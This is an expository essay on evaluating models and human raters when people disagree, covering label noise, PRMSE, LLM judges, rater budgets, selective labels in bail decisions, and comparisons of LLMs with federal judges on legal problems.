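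Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of the designs. The raters in the original dataset were 74% white. The share of non-white members was 2.9 times as large in the moderators' juries, whose verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's on an average of 13.6% of comments. These tended to be comments that had already divided the raters. But the jury program also predicted ratings better in general, so some of the changed verdicts may have come from better predictions and not from the choice of jurors. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed to run the same program with a jury that matched the original raters.

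One objection is that this turns a question of values into a software setting. A company could choose jurors who will give the verdict it wants, or leave out the people a comment harms. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge both dangers and add that a platform could use the jury to avoid taking a position on what it allows and to escape blame for its decisions. The jurors never see the comment, so they can't object to the verdict, and a predicted jury can't replace a human panel as a benchmark for another model.

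They reply that majority voting makes the same choice without anyone noticing. Its jury is whoever signed up for the work, and the largest group usually wins. Often nobody can find out who those raters were. *Web(er) of Hate* found that 78 of the datasets it surveyed, more than half, report nothing about their raters' demographics.

The reply convincingly answers the charge that jury learning introduces a value choice, because any method that turns divided opinions into one label has to make one. It doesn't settle who should control the setting. Gordon and colleagues recommend that organisations publish the make-up of their juries and let the people affected try alternatives. Their program can also find the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its verdict. If replacing one of 12 jurors is enough, a person should probably look at the comment.

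## How disagreement changes evaluation results

Suppose the labels on a set of yes-or-no questions are right 89.6% of the time, as when three independent raters who are each right 80% of the time take a majority vote. A model answers 95% of the questions correctly, and its errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels. It matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so it scores

0.896 × 0.95 + 0.104 × 0.05 = 0.856, or 85.6%

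Another model reproduces every label, including the mistakes. It scores 100%, although it is right only 89.6% of the time. On a leaderboard, it would be 14 points ahead of the better model.

Label errors distort the results of strong models most. Even a model that made no mistakes would score only 89.6% here, so a model with a higher score must be repeating some of the label errors. The model that is right 95% of the time is marked wrong on 14.4% of the questions, and on more than two thirds of those the model is right and the label is wrong. For a model that is right 70% of the time, label errors account for only about a fifth of the answers marked wrong.

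If the label errors are unrelated to any model's errors, the models stay in the right order on average, but each gap between them shrinks to 79% of its true size. The order can reverse when some models repeat more of the label mistakes than others. A model's score differs from its real accuracy by

0.104 × (2e − 1)

where e is the share of the mislabelled questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer. A model that is two points less accurate than its rival will therefore still rank higher if it repeats ten more of every 100 label mistakes. A lead of a point or two on such a test may mean only that the winner has learned more of the raters' habits.

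A researcher who knows how accurate the labels are can undo the shrinkage. For the 95% model, (0.856 − 0.104) / (0.896 − 0.104) gives 0.95. But this works only if the model's errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels. For the model that copied every label, the same formula gives an accuracy of 113%.

### Removing rater error from the score

Essay-scoring researchers have studied this problem with scores on a scale. In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) simulated true scores for 10,000 responses, then added random errors to create 200 raters and 25 scoring programs. They had to simulate the data because nobody knows the true scores of real essays.

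One program's scores correlated at 0.69 with the average of two unreliable raters, whose scores correlated at 0.40 with each other. The same program scores correlated at 0.86 with the average of two reliable raters, whose scores correlated at 0.80 with each other. Subtracting human–human agreement, as the usual essay-scoring criteria do, didn't correct for rater reliability. The program seemed to beat human agreement by 0.30 with the unreliable raters but by only 0.05 with the reliable ones.

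Loukina and colleagues then tested each program against a different pair of raters, as happens when research teams use different datasets. The subtraction method ranked some nearly perfect programs below mediocre ones. The programs ranked in the correct order when they were all tested against the same pair of raters.

Rater agreement varies enough in real data to affect evaluation results. Loukina and colleagues cite a public collection of essays in which the correlation between raters ranges from 0.63 to 0.85, depending on the essay question. If the raters' errors are random, a perfect program would correlate with one rater at about 0.79 on the question with the lowest agreement and 0.92 on the question with the highest.

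Their solution is a measure from educational testing called *proportional reduction in mean squared error* (PRMSE). It compares the program with the true score, meaning the average score a response would get over an unlimited number of independent ratings:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared difference between program and true score) / (variance of true scores)

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the program does no better than giving every response the average score. Researchers can't observe true scores, but they can estimate both parts of the formula if two randomly chosen raters independently score some of the responses. They estimate the error variance of a single rating as half the mean squared difference between the two raters' scores, then subtract it from the other figures. The table shows an invented example in which careful and careless raters score the same essays.

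| | Careful raters | Careless raters |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of one rater's scores | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Mean squared difference between two raters | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Error variance (half of that) | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Variance of true scores | 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 | 1.10 − 0.55 = 0.55 |
| Mean squared difference, program and one rater | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Mean squared difference, program and true score | 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11 | 0.66 − 0.55 = 0.11 |
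| Uncorrected measure | 1 − 0.36 / 0.80 = 0.55 | 1 − 0.66 / 1.10 = 0.40 |
| PRMSE | 1 − 0.11 / 0.55 = 0.80 | 1 − 0.11 / 0.55 = 0.80 |

The uncorrected measure falls from 0.55 to 0.40 when the raters get worse, while PRMSE stays at 0.80. However, PRMSE corrects only for random error, so a program still gets credit for any bias it shares with the raters.

*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) applies PRMSE to AI graders of school work, alongside quadratic weighted kappa. It treats a grader as acceptable if its PRMSE is high and comparable to that of a second human rater. However, Casabianca and other ETS researchers note that there is no widely accepted PRMSE threshold for putting a scoring program into use.

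### Scoring against the spread of votes

PRMSE assumes that a response has one true score. When raters disagree because a text allows several readings, researchers can instead check how well a model predicts the split. Suppose three of five raters call a comment offensive. One model gives "offensive" a probability of 90%, and another gives it 55%. Both match the majority, so both count as correct when measuring accuracy, but the second is far closer to the 60% of raters who chose "offensive".

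A common way to measure this is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which for each case adds up

h × log(h / m)

over the possible answers, where h is the share of people who chose an answer and m is the model's probability for it. It is zero for a perfect match. Here it is 0.31 for the first model and 0.005 for the second.

In *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) used measures of this kind on 1,482 tweets about vaccination and immigration. Five people judged whether each tweet contained an argument with an unstated step. In one tweet, the writer argues that the covid vaccine doesn't work because vaccines aren't created in 24 hours. The unstated step is that the covid vaccine was created in that time.

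Every fine-tuned model stalled at an F1 score of about 0.67 against the majority labels, whatever the amount of data or type of label. A later model, trained to predict how the five votes would split, had no better an F1 score than the basic text model, but its predictions were closer to the real votes on every measure of their distribution. A researcher who looked only at F1 would have missed this improvement. The plateau at 0.67 is consistent with a limit set by the raters' disagreement, though a stronger kind of model might still get past it.

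Scoring a model against the spread of human answers is a poor choice when there is a right answer. If four of five radiologists spot a cancer, a model that is 99% sure of the cancer should not lose marks for failing to predict that the fifth would miss it.

### Rankings that survive a change of raters

People often read an evaluation for its ranking, which is hard to trust if it changes when a few raters drop out. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) defines stability as the average Kendall's tau between the ranking from all the raters and the rankings from random subsets of them. Kendall's tau is a correlation that equals 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

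Majority voting can make rankings unstable because one departing rater may flip a label. STABLEVAL estimates each rater's error rates much as the Dawid–Skene model does, but it keeps the resulting probabilities instead of choosing the likeliest answer. An output's credit is

credit = Σ (probability of each quality level × value of that level)

and a system's score is its average credit. Suppose an answer has a 45% chance of being correct (worth 1), a 40% chance of being partly correct (worth 0.5) and a 15% chance of being wrong (worth 0). Its credit is 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65. If a rater leaves and the first two probabilities swap, the credit falls only to 0.625. A method that picks the likeliest level would cut the answer's mark from 1 to 0.5.

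Bonagiri and colleagues compared the methods on four existing datasets. The last three columns show the average standard deviation of a system's rank when the raters changed.

| Dataset | Systems | Raters | Cases with unanimous ratings | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 6 | 65 | 16.6% | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse (abusive conversations) | 2 | 8 | 78.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
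| QAGS (accuracy of summaries) | 2 | 169 | 65.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 6 | 2 | 69.2% | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

STABLEVAL was more stable only on MT-Bench, where raters disagreed most. It raised one system's score there from 0.478 to 0.622, but all six systems ranked the same as under majority voting. Counting ties differently affected the ranking more. When Bonagiri and colleagues counted a tie as a win, GPT-3.5 Turbo overtook GPT-4. ConvAbuse and QAGS each compare just two systems with clearly different scores, so any sensible method would rank them the same way. On MSLR, which has two raters and 39 summaries, STABLEVAL did slightly worse, probably because it had too little data to estimate the raters' error rates.

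In simulations with known answers, Dawid–Skene labels produced rankings as stable as STABLEVAL's, and their scores were more accurate. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from weighting the raters, and less from keeping the probabilities. Stability alone also doesn't make a ranking useful, since an alphabetical list of the systems would be perfectly stable.

When experts want different things, a single ranking may not be useful. In *LegalBench2*, Guha has several attorneys compare responses to legal tasks and proposes a separate leaderboard for each attorney. A law firm could then choose a model that suits the lawyers who will use it.

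### Judges and forced choices

All these problems also affect LLM judges, because researchers usually choose a judge by how well it matches human labels. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe another problem, *rating indeterminacy*, in which a rater finds more than one answer reasonable, perhaps because the case lacks context or the instructions are vague. Most rating tasks make the rater pick one answer anyway, so the record looks the same as if the rater had been certain.

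Suppose people judge 100 comments for toxicity. They consider "no" the only reasonable answer for 60 comments, "yes" the only one for 10, and either answer reasonable for 30. When they have to choose, they answer "no" on all 30. Judge A rates the same answers as reasonable but chooses "yes" on the 30, so it matches people's choices on only 70 comments. Judge B rates "no" as the only reasonable answer for the 30 and matches people's choices on all 100. A platform that wants to remove anything readers could reasonably call toxic needs to catch 40 comments. A would catch all 40 and B only 10, but the usual test, which measures agreement with forced choices, would select B. The Alternative Annotator Test has the same problem if it relies on forced choices.

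Guerdan and colleagues prefer *response sets*, in which raters mark every answer they find reasonable. They proved that, under their model of how raters choose, nobody can infer response sets from forced choices unless the task has an option for each possible set. A yes/no task, for example, would need a "maybe" for cases where both answers are reasonable. Without such options, infinitely many patterns of opinion fit the same forced choices.

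They tested eight LLMs as judges on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. Each judge rated every item ten times in both formats. The human ratings came from existing datasets and were all forced choices, so the researchers had to model the human response sets. Their parameter β is the chance that a rater who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. In the example above, people answered "no" on 90 comments and would have accepted "yes" on 30 of them, so β is one third.

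The judges' β ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 when they rated the fluency of summaries. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges when scored against forced-choice labels, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When scored against the modelled response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. The conference version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers nine LLMs and reports a largest loss of 31%.

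Those percentages depend on the assumed values of β, which the researchers took from the range they had measured in LLMs. People may fall outside that range, and β may vary between items within a task, which the model doesn't allow for. The experiments show that a common way of choosing a judge can go badly wrong under plausible conditions, but not how often it does.

The remedies are fairly inexpensive. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option where possible, and otherwise asking raters for every reasonable answer (a response set), which takes more thought and may cost more. For an existing forced-choice dataset, collecting both forced choices and response sets on 100 items was enough to choose judges almost as well as with full response sets. If researchers have only forced choices, KL divergence from the human shares usually works best, and it came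 close to the response-set measure until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Matching rates and kappa were poor guides even at low values of β.

The form of the question also affected the results when practising lawyers did the rating. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted an LLM to write answers at three intended levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. Lawyers scored some answers against a detailed checklist and compared others in pairs. The order implied by the paired comparisons correlated with the intended order at 0.908 on average, against 0.150 for the checklist scores, and the comparisons took less than half the time. LLM judges showed the same pattern.

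Each task has only three answers to rank, so a few changed judgments can change that correlation substantially. The gap was smaller for single judgments, which favoured the better answer 66.9% of the time with paired comparisons and 54.2% with checklists.

### When models agree with each other

Checking an LLM judge against another LLM is cheaper than collecting human ratings, but it can be misleading, as an astronomy study shows. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tested whether computer-generated research questions anticipated later science. One question was whether an apparent shortage of water on a distant planet was real or an artifact of the analysis. Raters read each question with the abstracts of later papers and decided whether those papers had answered it, partly addressed it, raised it without resolving it, or ignored it.

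Two human raters, Mao (as a non-expert) and a commissioned team of professional annotators, labelled the same 90 questions as five LLMs. Neither human rater knew which system had written a question or what the models had answered. The human raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.17. The models' kappas were between 0.17 and 0.26 with the professional team, and between −0.03 and 0.10 with Mao. But two leading models from different companies, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave identical labels to 67 of the 90 questions, a kappa of 0.60.

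Checking one of these models only against the other would have made it seem more than twice as reliable as the comparison with people suggests. With 90 questions, the 95% interval is roughly 0.02 to 0.32 for the human raters and 0.46 to 0.74 for the two models, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The models' kappas with the professional team differ too little to rank the models.

Agreement between models is weak evidence of validity because models can share mistakes. They learn from much of the same text, and developers train them in similar ways. In Mao's study, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo agreed more than any other pair, with a kappa of 0.71. They chose the label "answered" only two and four times in 90, while GPT-4.1 chose it 25 times. Their agreement seems to come more from shared caution than from a shared understanding of astronomy.

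The human figure is also uncertain because it comes from a single pair of raters. One was a non-expert who was readier to call a question answered, and two astronomers might have agreed better. Mao still reasonably concludes that the four categories are too loosely defined to serve as a standard for people or models, and that a new version should show adequate agreement between humans before anyone scores a judge against it.

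Mao also ran a check that needed no human labels. GPT-4.1 judged each question again with papers retrieved for a different question, and the share of questions it labeled at least partly addressed or raised fell from 74% to 20%. Its answers therefore depended on the evidence and not just on the topic, although it should have found no connection in the remaining 20%. Replacing the label names with neutral codes but keeping the definitions also changed many of its answers (a kappa of 0.57 with the originals), so they depended partly on the names.

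Comparisons between systems were more consistent across judges than absolute rates were. Mao used each of three judges to check four conclusions about which question generators did better. Nine of the 12 results confirmed the conclusion, and the other three were ties in which the judge gave neither system the label in question. However, all three judges were OpenAI models, so a shared preference could explain the consistency.

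### More cases or more raters

A team with money for 1,000 ratings can have one person rate each of 1,000 cases or ten people rate each of 100. If the score is an average rating and different people rate each case, the variance of that average is

V(cases) / N + V(raters) / (N × K)

where N is the number of cases, K is the number of raters per case, V(cases) measures how much cases differ from one another and V(raters) how much people differ on the same case. With a fixed budget B = N × K, this becomes

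(K × V(cases) + V(raters)) / B

so each extra rater per case makes the average less precise. Suppose V(cases) is 0.09 and V(raters) is 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 ratings, the standard error is 1.6 points with one rater per case and 3.3 points with ten.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same thing with real ratings. For a fixed budget, rankings of systems were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings each on half as many documents.

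*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) seems to contradict this. In simulations based on seven datasets, using fewer cases with as many as 100 ratings each could make a comparison of two models more reproducible for the same money. The studies probably measure different things. One rating per case is enough for an average, but a measure that depends on how people split on a case needs many raters.

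Both calculations become too optimistic if they treat every rating as coming from a new person. Usually each rater handles many cases, and a strict rater lowers the score on all of them. This adds a term, V(strictness) / R, where R is the number of different raters, and adding cases does nothing to reduce it. If raters' strictness has a standard deviation of 10 points and five people do all the work, this term alone gives a standard error of 4.5 points. (It largely cancels out in a comparison if the same people rate both models.)

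Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect by resampling real ratings. They created one artificial model that answered like the human raters and a worse one with 30% of its answers scrambled, then looked for the smallest budget at which a test could distinguish them. The table shows results from the versions that tracked which rater gave each rating.

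| Ratings | Measure | Smallest budget that worked | Best number of raters per case | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, chatbot safety | Match with the most common answer | 5,000 | 40 | 125 |
| DICES, chatbot safety | Distance from the spread of votes | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Toxicity of online comments | Match with the most common answer | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity of online comments | Distance from the spread of votes | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |

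An evaluator who ignored which person gave each toxicity rating would have estimated that 500 ratings were enough for either measure. That is a fifth of the data needed to compare models by the most common answer.

The table also shows that no single number of raters suits every project. Pandita and colleagues cite earlier work recommending more than ten raters per case, with a total budget of 1,000 ratings or less. That is good advice for studying how opinion divides, but ten conversations are too few to test a chatbot. The simulated model was worse by the same amount everywhere because the researchers scrambled its answers at random. A real model may fail mainly on sarcasm or medical questions, and ten conversations may include neither. A sensible plan is to run a pilot with many raters on a few dozen cases to see how much they disagree, then divide the rest of the budget according to the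 measure the study will report.

### What to report about the raters

Readers can judge how far disagreement affected a result only if the evaluators describe their raters. Besides the details that the STREAM standard asks for, such as the number of raters and their qualifications, a report should give the raters' pay, how many people rated each case and how many cases each person rated. It should also reproduce the question and the answer options, because leaving out a "maybe" option or changing the rule for ties can change which system wins.

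Evaluators should report human–human agreement alongside the model's score and explain how they turned votes into labels. If they release the individual ratings, they should give each rater an anonymous identifier that stays the same across cases. Pandita and colleagues note that standard evaluations often lack these identifiers. Without them, nobody can separate a strict rater from a difficult case or calculate a margin of error that accounts for how results might vary with different raters. For an LLM judge, Mao recommends publishing how often it used each label, since a judge that almost always gives the same answer can't distinguish between systems.

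Evaluators should also disclose any part that models played in making the labels. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that its raters, recruited through the online platform Prolific, did not fully agree. It also acknowledges that the labels for one task came partly from a consensus of LLM judges, which weakens its findings about the judges' accuracy. A reader who didn't know this could mistake a judge's agreement with other models for accuracy.

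## What agreement with people shows about validity

A model can agree with people as closely as they agree with one another and still decide badly, because both may be wrong in the same way. An argument from agreement to validity needs four premises:

1. The people are usually right about cases of this kind.
2. The test cases resemble the ones the model will meet in use.
3. The model agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other.
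4. The agreement does not come from a bias the model shares with people, or from a shortcut that works only on the test.

If all four hold, the model is probably about as accurate as the people on such cases. An agreement study directly tests only the third.

A model's accuracy depends on how many of people's mistakes it repeats, as well as on how often it agrees with them. Suppose a person is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and the model gives the same answer in 82%, which is how often two such people would agree if their errors were independent. The model's accuracy could be anywhere from 72%, if it repeats all the person's mistakes, to 92%, if it repeats none. In the first case, it is wrong on the 10% of cases the person gets wrong and on the 18% where the two disagree. Its accuracy is 90%, the same as the person's, only if its errors are independent of the person's.

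When people are less accurate, agreement with them is even weaker evidence that a model is accurate. If people are right in 60% of cases, two of them will match in 52%. A model that also matches them in 52% could be right in anywhere from 12% to 92% of cases.

### Objections to each premise

People's agreement with one another can't establish that they are usually right. Two people who are each right in only 10% of yes-or-no cases would still agree in 82% of them if their errors were independent. Specialists who all trained on the same mistaken rule could also agree while being mostly wrong on the cases it covers. But researchers can often check some of the cases in another way, as the MYCIN team did when it compared prescriptions with the organism the laboratory eventually found. If people do well on the cases that can be checked, it is reasonable to trust them on similar cases that can't.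 This argument is weaker in fields such as law, where often no later event shows who was right.

Test cases may differ from the cases a model will eventually handle because researchers use whatever cases they can get. For example, Posner and Saran (2026) point out in *Judge AI* that most disputes settle or end without a published opinion, so published cases are unrepresentative. Suppose a model agrees with judges on 95% of routine cases and 60% of unusual ones. If 10% of the test cases are unusual, its overall agreement is 91.5%, but in a court where 40% are unusual, it would be 81%. Researchers can correct for this by measuring agreement separately for each type of case and reweighting the results, provided the test includes enough cases of every type.

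Choosing a different panel can reverse the result of a comparison. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the same appeal to 31 US federal judges and 91 students at elite law schools. Sympathy for the defendant was strongly associated with the judges' decisions, while the law was not. For the students it was the other way around. A model could therefore pass an equivalence test against one group and fail it against the other. Choosing the group that is more likely to be right would require knowing the right answer, and legal scholars disagree about the answer in this appeal.

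Shared bias is a serious worry with LLMs because they learn from text that people wrote. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* reports that models decided more consistently than human jurors but showed similar biases, particularly against White defendants and in cases with multiple accusations. Comparing a model with a larger human panel would not expose a bias they share. It can be just as hard to detect a shortcut, such as a model recalling the court's answer because the published case and its outcome were in its training data.

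Researchers can test for both problems by altering the cases. They change a fact that should affect the decision and check that the decision changes, then change a fact that should not affect it and check that the decision stays the same. A model that repeats a memorized outcome will fail the first check, and one that reproduces a human prejudice will fail the second. This method can find only the biases that researchers think to test for, but it doesn't require a human panel to supply correct answers.

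### Decisions that hide their own outcomes

Later events are often the best check on whether people or models are right, but a decision can prevent anyone from seeing the event that would test it. When a judge detains someone who has been arrested, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*.

Scoring a program only on the people whom judges released, whose later behaviour is on record, can be misleading because judges choose whom to release partly for reasons that never reach the file. A judge may detain a man who threatened a witness in the corridor and release another with the same age and criminal record. If the released man behaved well, the detained man would look safer than he was, and a program that recommended releasing both would score too highly.

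*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) works out how much a randomised trial can recover despite this. It applies the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release an arrested person on a *signature bond*, which requires no deposit, or to impose *cash bail*. Cash bail doesn't always mean jail, since some people pay it. A scoring formula called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond.

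The judge saw the PSA in a randomly chosen set of cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests, 1,891 cases in all, to reduce the risk that the judge's experience with one case would affect another. They could observe one kind of mistake, releasing someone on a signature bond who then committed a new crime, but not the other, imposing cash bail on someone who would not have committed a new crime if released.

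An invented example with 1,000 people in each group shows how the trial gets around this.

| | Judge alone | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature bond, new crime | 200 | 180 |
| Released on a signature bond, no new crime | 500 | 510 |
| Cash bail, so behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 300 | 310 |

Because the groups were formed at random, they should contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime if released. The judge with the score released ten more of these people and must therefore have imposed unnecessary cash bail on ten fewer. Mistaken releases also fell by 20, so the score prevented 30 mistakes per 1,000 cases. We can calculate this difference even though we don't know how many cash bail orders were unnecessary in either group.

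It is harder to estimate how the score would do by itself, because no case in the trial was left to it. But researchers can calculate its recommendation for every case. Suppose a judge deciding alone released 700 people and imposed cash bail on 300. The score would have imposed cash bail on 100 of the 700, and 30 of those 100 went on to commit a crime. Following the score in those cases would have prevented 30 mistakes and created 70. The score would also have released 50 of the 300. Nobody knows whether those 50 would have committed crimes if released, so releasing them could have meant anything from 50 fewer mistakes to 50 more. Overall, the score alone could have made anywhere from 10 fewer mistakes than the judge to 90 more.

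Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated limits of this kind and used both halves of the trial to narrow them. The limits are informative when a score rarely recommends releasing people whom the judge did not release. Dane County was fairly close to this situation. The judge went against the PSA's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, and in those cases the recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision.

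The judge agreed with the PSA about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but did not make significantly fewer mistakes, either by imposing unnecessary cash bail or by releasing people mistakenly. Used alone, the PSA would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge did, with no clear difference in mistaken releases. The same was true of Llama 3, an older LLM from Meta, given the same inputs as the PSA.

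Whether this makes the judge better depends on how bad each mistake is relative to the other. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge clearly preferable to the PSA if one unnecessary cash bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as one mistaken release. At lower ratios, including 1, where the two mistakes are equally bad, the result was ambiguous. The PSA was not clearly preferable at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

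The researchers present these results as an illustration of the method because the data were interim and covered about 40% of the cases in the trial. Their definition of a mistake also depends only on what a person would do on a signature bond, not on whether cash bail would have prevented the crime. The trial is also little guide to how a current LLM would do with the whole file. But it does show that a 30% disagreement rate could not have settled who was deciding better. To settle that, the researchers needed the outcomes, the randomisation and a view about how harmful it is to jail people needlessly compared with making other mistakes.

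### What people know and the model doesn't

People can predict less accurately than a program and still have information that the program wasn't given. A doctor might notice something no form records, such as a patient getting weaker, but weigh the recorded facts so badly that a simple formula is more accurate overall. Comparing only their accuracy would suggest replacing the doctor with the formula, but the hospital would then lose the doctor's observation.

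Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for such extra knowledge and tried it on 3,617 patients with bleeding in the digestive tract at three emergency departments. Doctors decided whether to hospitalise each one. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, rates each patient's risk from 0 to 23 using nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers counted a patient as needing hospital if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and were readmitted within 30 days.

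| Who goes to hospital | Share hospitalised | Correct decisions | Share of patients needing hospital who were admitted | Share of other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were right in 55% of cases, compared with 79% for a cut-off of 7. This comparison is unfair to the doctors because it counts an unneeded night in hospital as equal to sending home someone who is bleeding dangerously. About 42% of the patients needed to be in hospital. For every 1,000 patients, using the cut-off of 7 would have sent home over 100 who needed to stay, while the doctors sent home about four. But even the cautious cut-off of 2 was right more often than the doctors, and it missed few patients who needed to stay.

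Alur and colleagues tested whether the doctors knew anything useful beyond the nine facts in the score by pairing patients who were identical on all nine. Suppose the doctors admitted one patient in a pair and sent the other home, and only one of them turned out to need hospital. If it was the admitted patient, swapping the two decisions would make both wrong. If it was the patient sent home, the swap would make both right. Doctors who knew nothing useful beyond the nine facts should produce equal numbers of each kind of pair, apart from chance differences.

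Among 1,000 pairs of patients, swapping the two patients' decisions would have made the decisions worse in 42 pairs and better in two. In the other 956, a swap would have made no difference because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. Chance would produce a split like that less than once in a thousand tries. The doctors were evidently using information that the score leaves out. They may have considered whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and may not appear in the patient's records.

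Admission itself may explain part of this result. Being in hospital makes an urgent procedure more likely, and the researchers counted such a procedure as proof that the patient needed hospital, so some admissions may have looked right because they led to a procedure. Alur and colleagues reply that different specialists usually decided on the procedure and that patients wrongly sent home would show up as readmissions. This reduces the problem, though they list the effect of decisions on outcomes among the limits of their method. The test also becomes impractical when a model uses hundreds of facts, because few patients will match on all of them. And it shows only that the nine facts are not enough, so a model given the doctor's notes might recover much of what the score misses.

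Giving a model and a panel of doctors the same written summary of a patient makes the comparison fair, but it also leaves out whatever the doctors would have learned by talking to the patient. A model that matches doctors on summaries could still do worse than they would on the ward.

### Decisions measured against a rule

Many legal decisions have no later outcome that could show whether they were right, but researchers can compare them with what the law requires. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran did this by testing LLMs on two problems that other researchers had given to federal judges.

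*Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) gave judges a case adapted from that of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav general whom an international tribunal convicted of helping another army commit war crimes and then cleared on appeal. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that the general's help was "specifically directed" at the crimes. Half the judges received a precedent that didn't require this proof, which supported upholding the conviction, and the other half received one that did, which supported overturning it.

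Spamann and Klöhn also varied the defendant's character. In one version he deeply regretted the violence and later helped run a reconciliation commission, and in the other he ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Neither description was relevant to the legal question. The judges spent 55 minutes on the case. On average they discounted the precedent and ruled more often for the sympathetic defendant, although law professors surveyed had predicted that the precedent would have more effect than the defendant's character.

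Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the same materials. Like the law students' decisions, its decisions followed the precedent regardless of the defendant's character, and prompts telling it to act like a federal judge did not make it behave like one. Memory of the real case probably doesn't explain this result, because GPT-4o's decision changed with the precedent, while the real appeal had only one outcome.

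Discounting the precedent is much easier to defend than letting a defendant's remorse affect the decision about his guilt. Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent as weak, and a weak precedent leaves room for disagreement, so the judges may not have been wrong to discount it.

Critics objected that a war crimes appeal is nothing like a judge's ordinary work. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, therefore used a routine car accident case. Klerman and Spamann (2022) had given the same case to 61 federal judges in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. A passenger, Beatrice Parker, was badly hurt while her friend Gary Rodgers was driving. Her damages for pain and suffering came to $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap, and the judge had to decide which state's law applied.

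Which state's law applied depended on where the court was. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota uses a looser standard, applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The study's materials were designed so that this would be the state where both friends lived.

| Court | Accident in | Both friends live in | Law the researchers counted as correct | Damages for pain and suffering |
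|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | $250,000 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | $750,000 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | $750,000 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | $250,000 |

Each of these came in two versions, one with a more sympathetic passenger and one with a more sympathetic driver, for a total of eight conditions. Each judge saw one condition and had 50 minutes with the court's findings, both sides' arguments and the full text of every legal source they cited.

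GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time. The judges did so 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Sympathy affected neither GPT-5 nor the judges. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. The only models that did worse than the judges were older ones that do not reason step by step before answering, and they did only slightly worse.

### Did the judges err?

The simplest explanation is that many of the judges got the law wrong. They had less than an hour, and their answers had no real consequences. This explanation is most persuasive for Wyoming, where the rule leaves a judge almost nothing to weigh once the place of the accident is known.

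A score of 52% could come from guesswork or, in this design, from firm habits. A judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case. One who always gave the passenger full compensation would be right in half the cases in each state. Klerman and Spamann found signs of both habits. A 2021 abstract of their study reports that many judges chose full compensation even when the law seemed to require the cap. Their summary for a legal blog, *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Lutzi, 2023), adds that judges who were supposed to use the "most significant relationship" standard tended to follow the place-of-accident rule instead.

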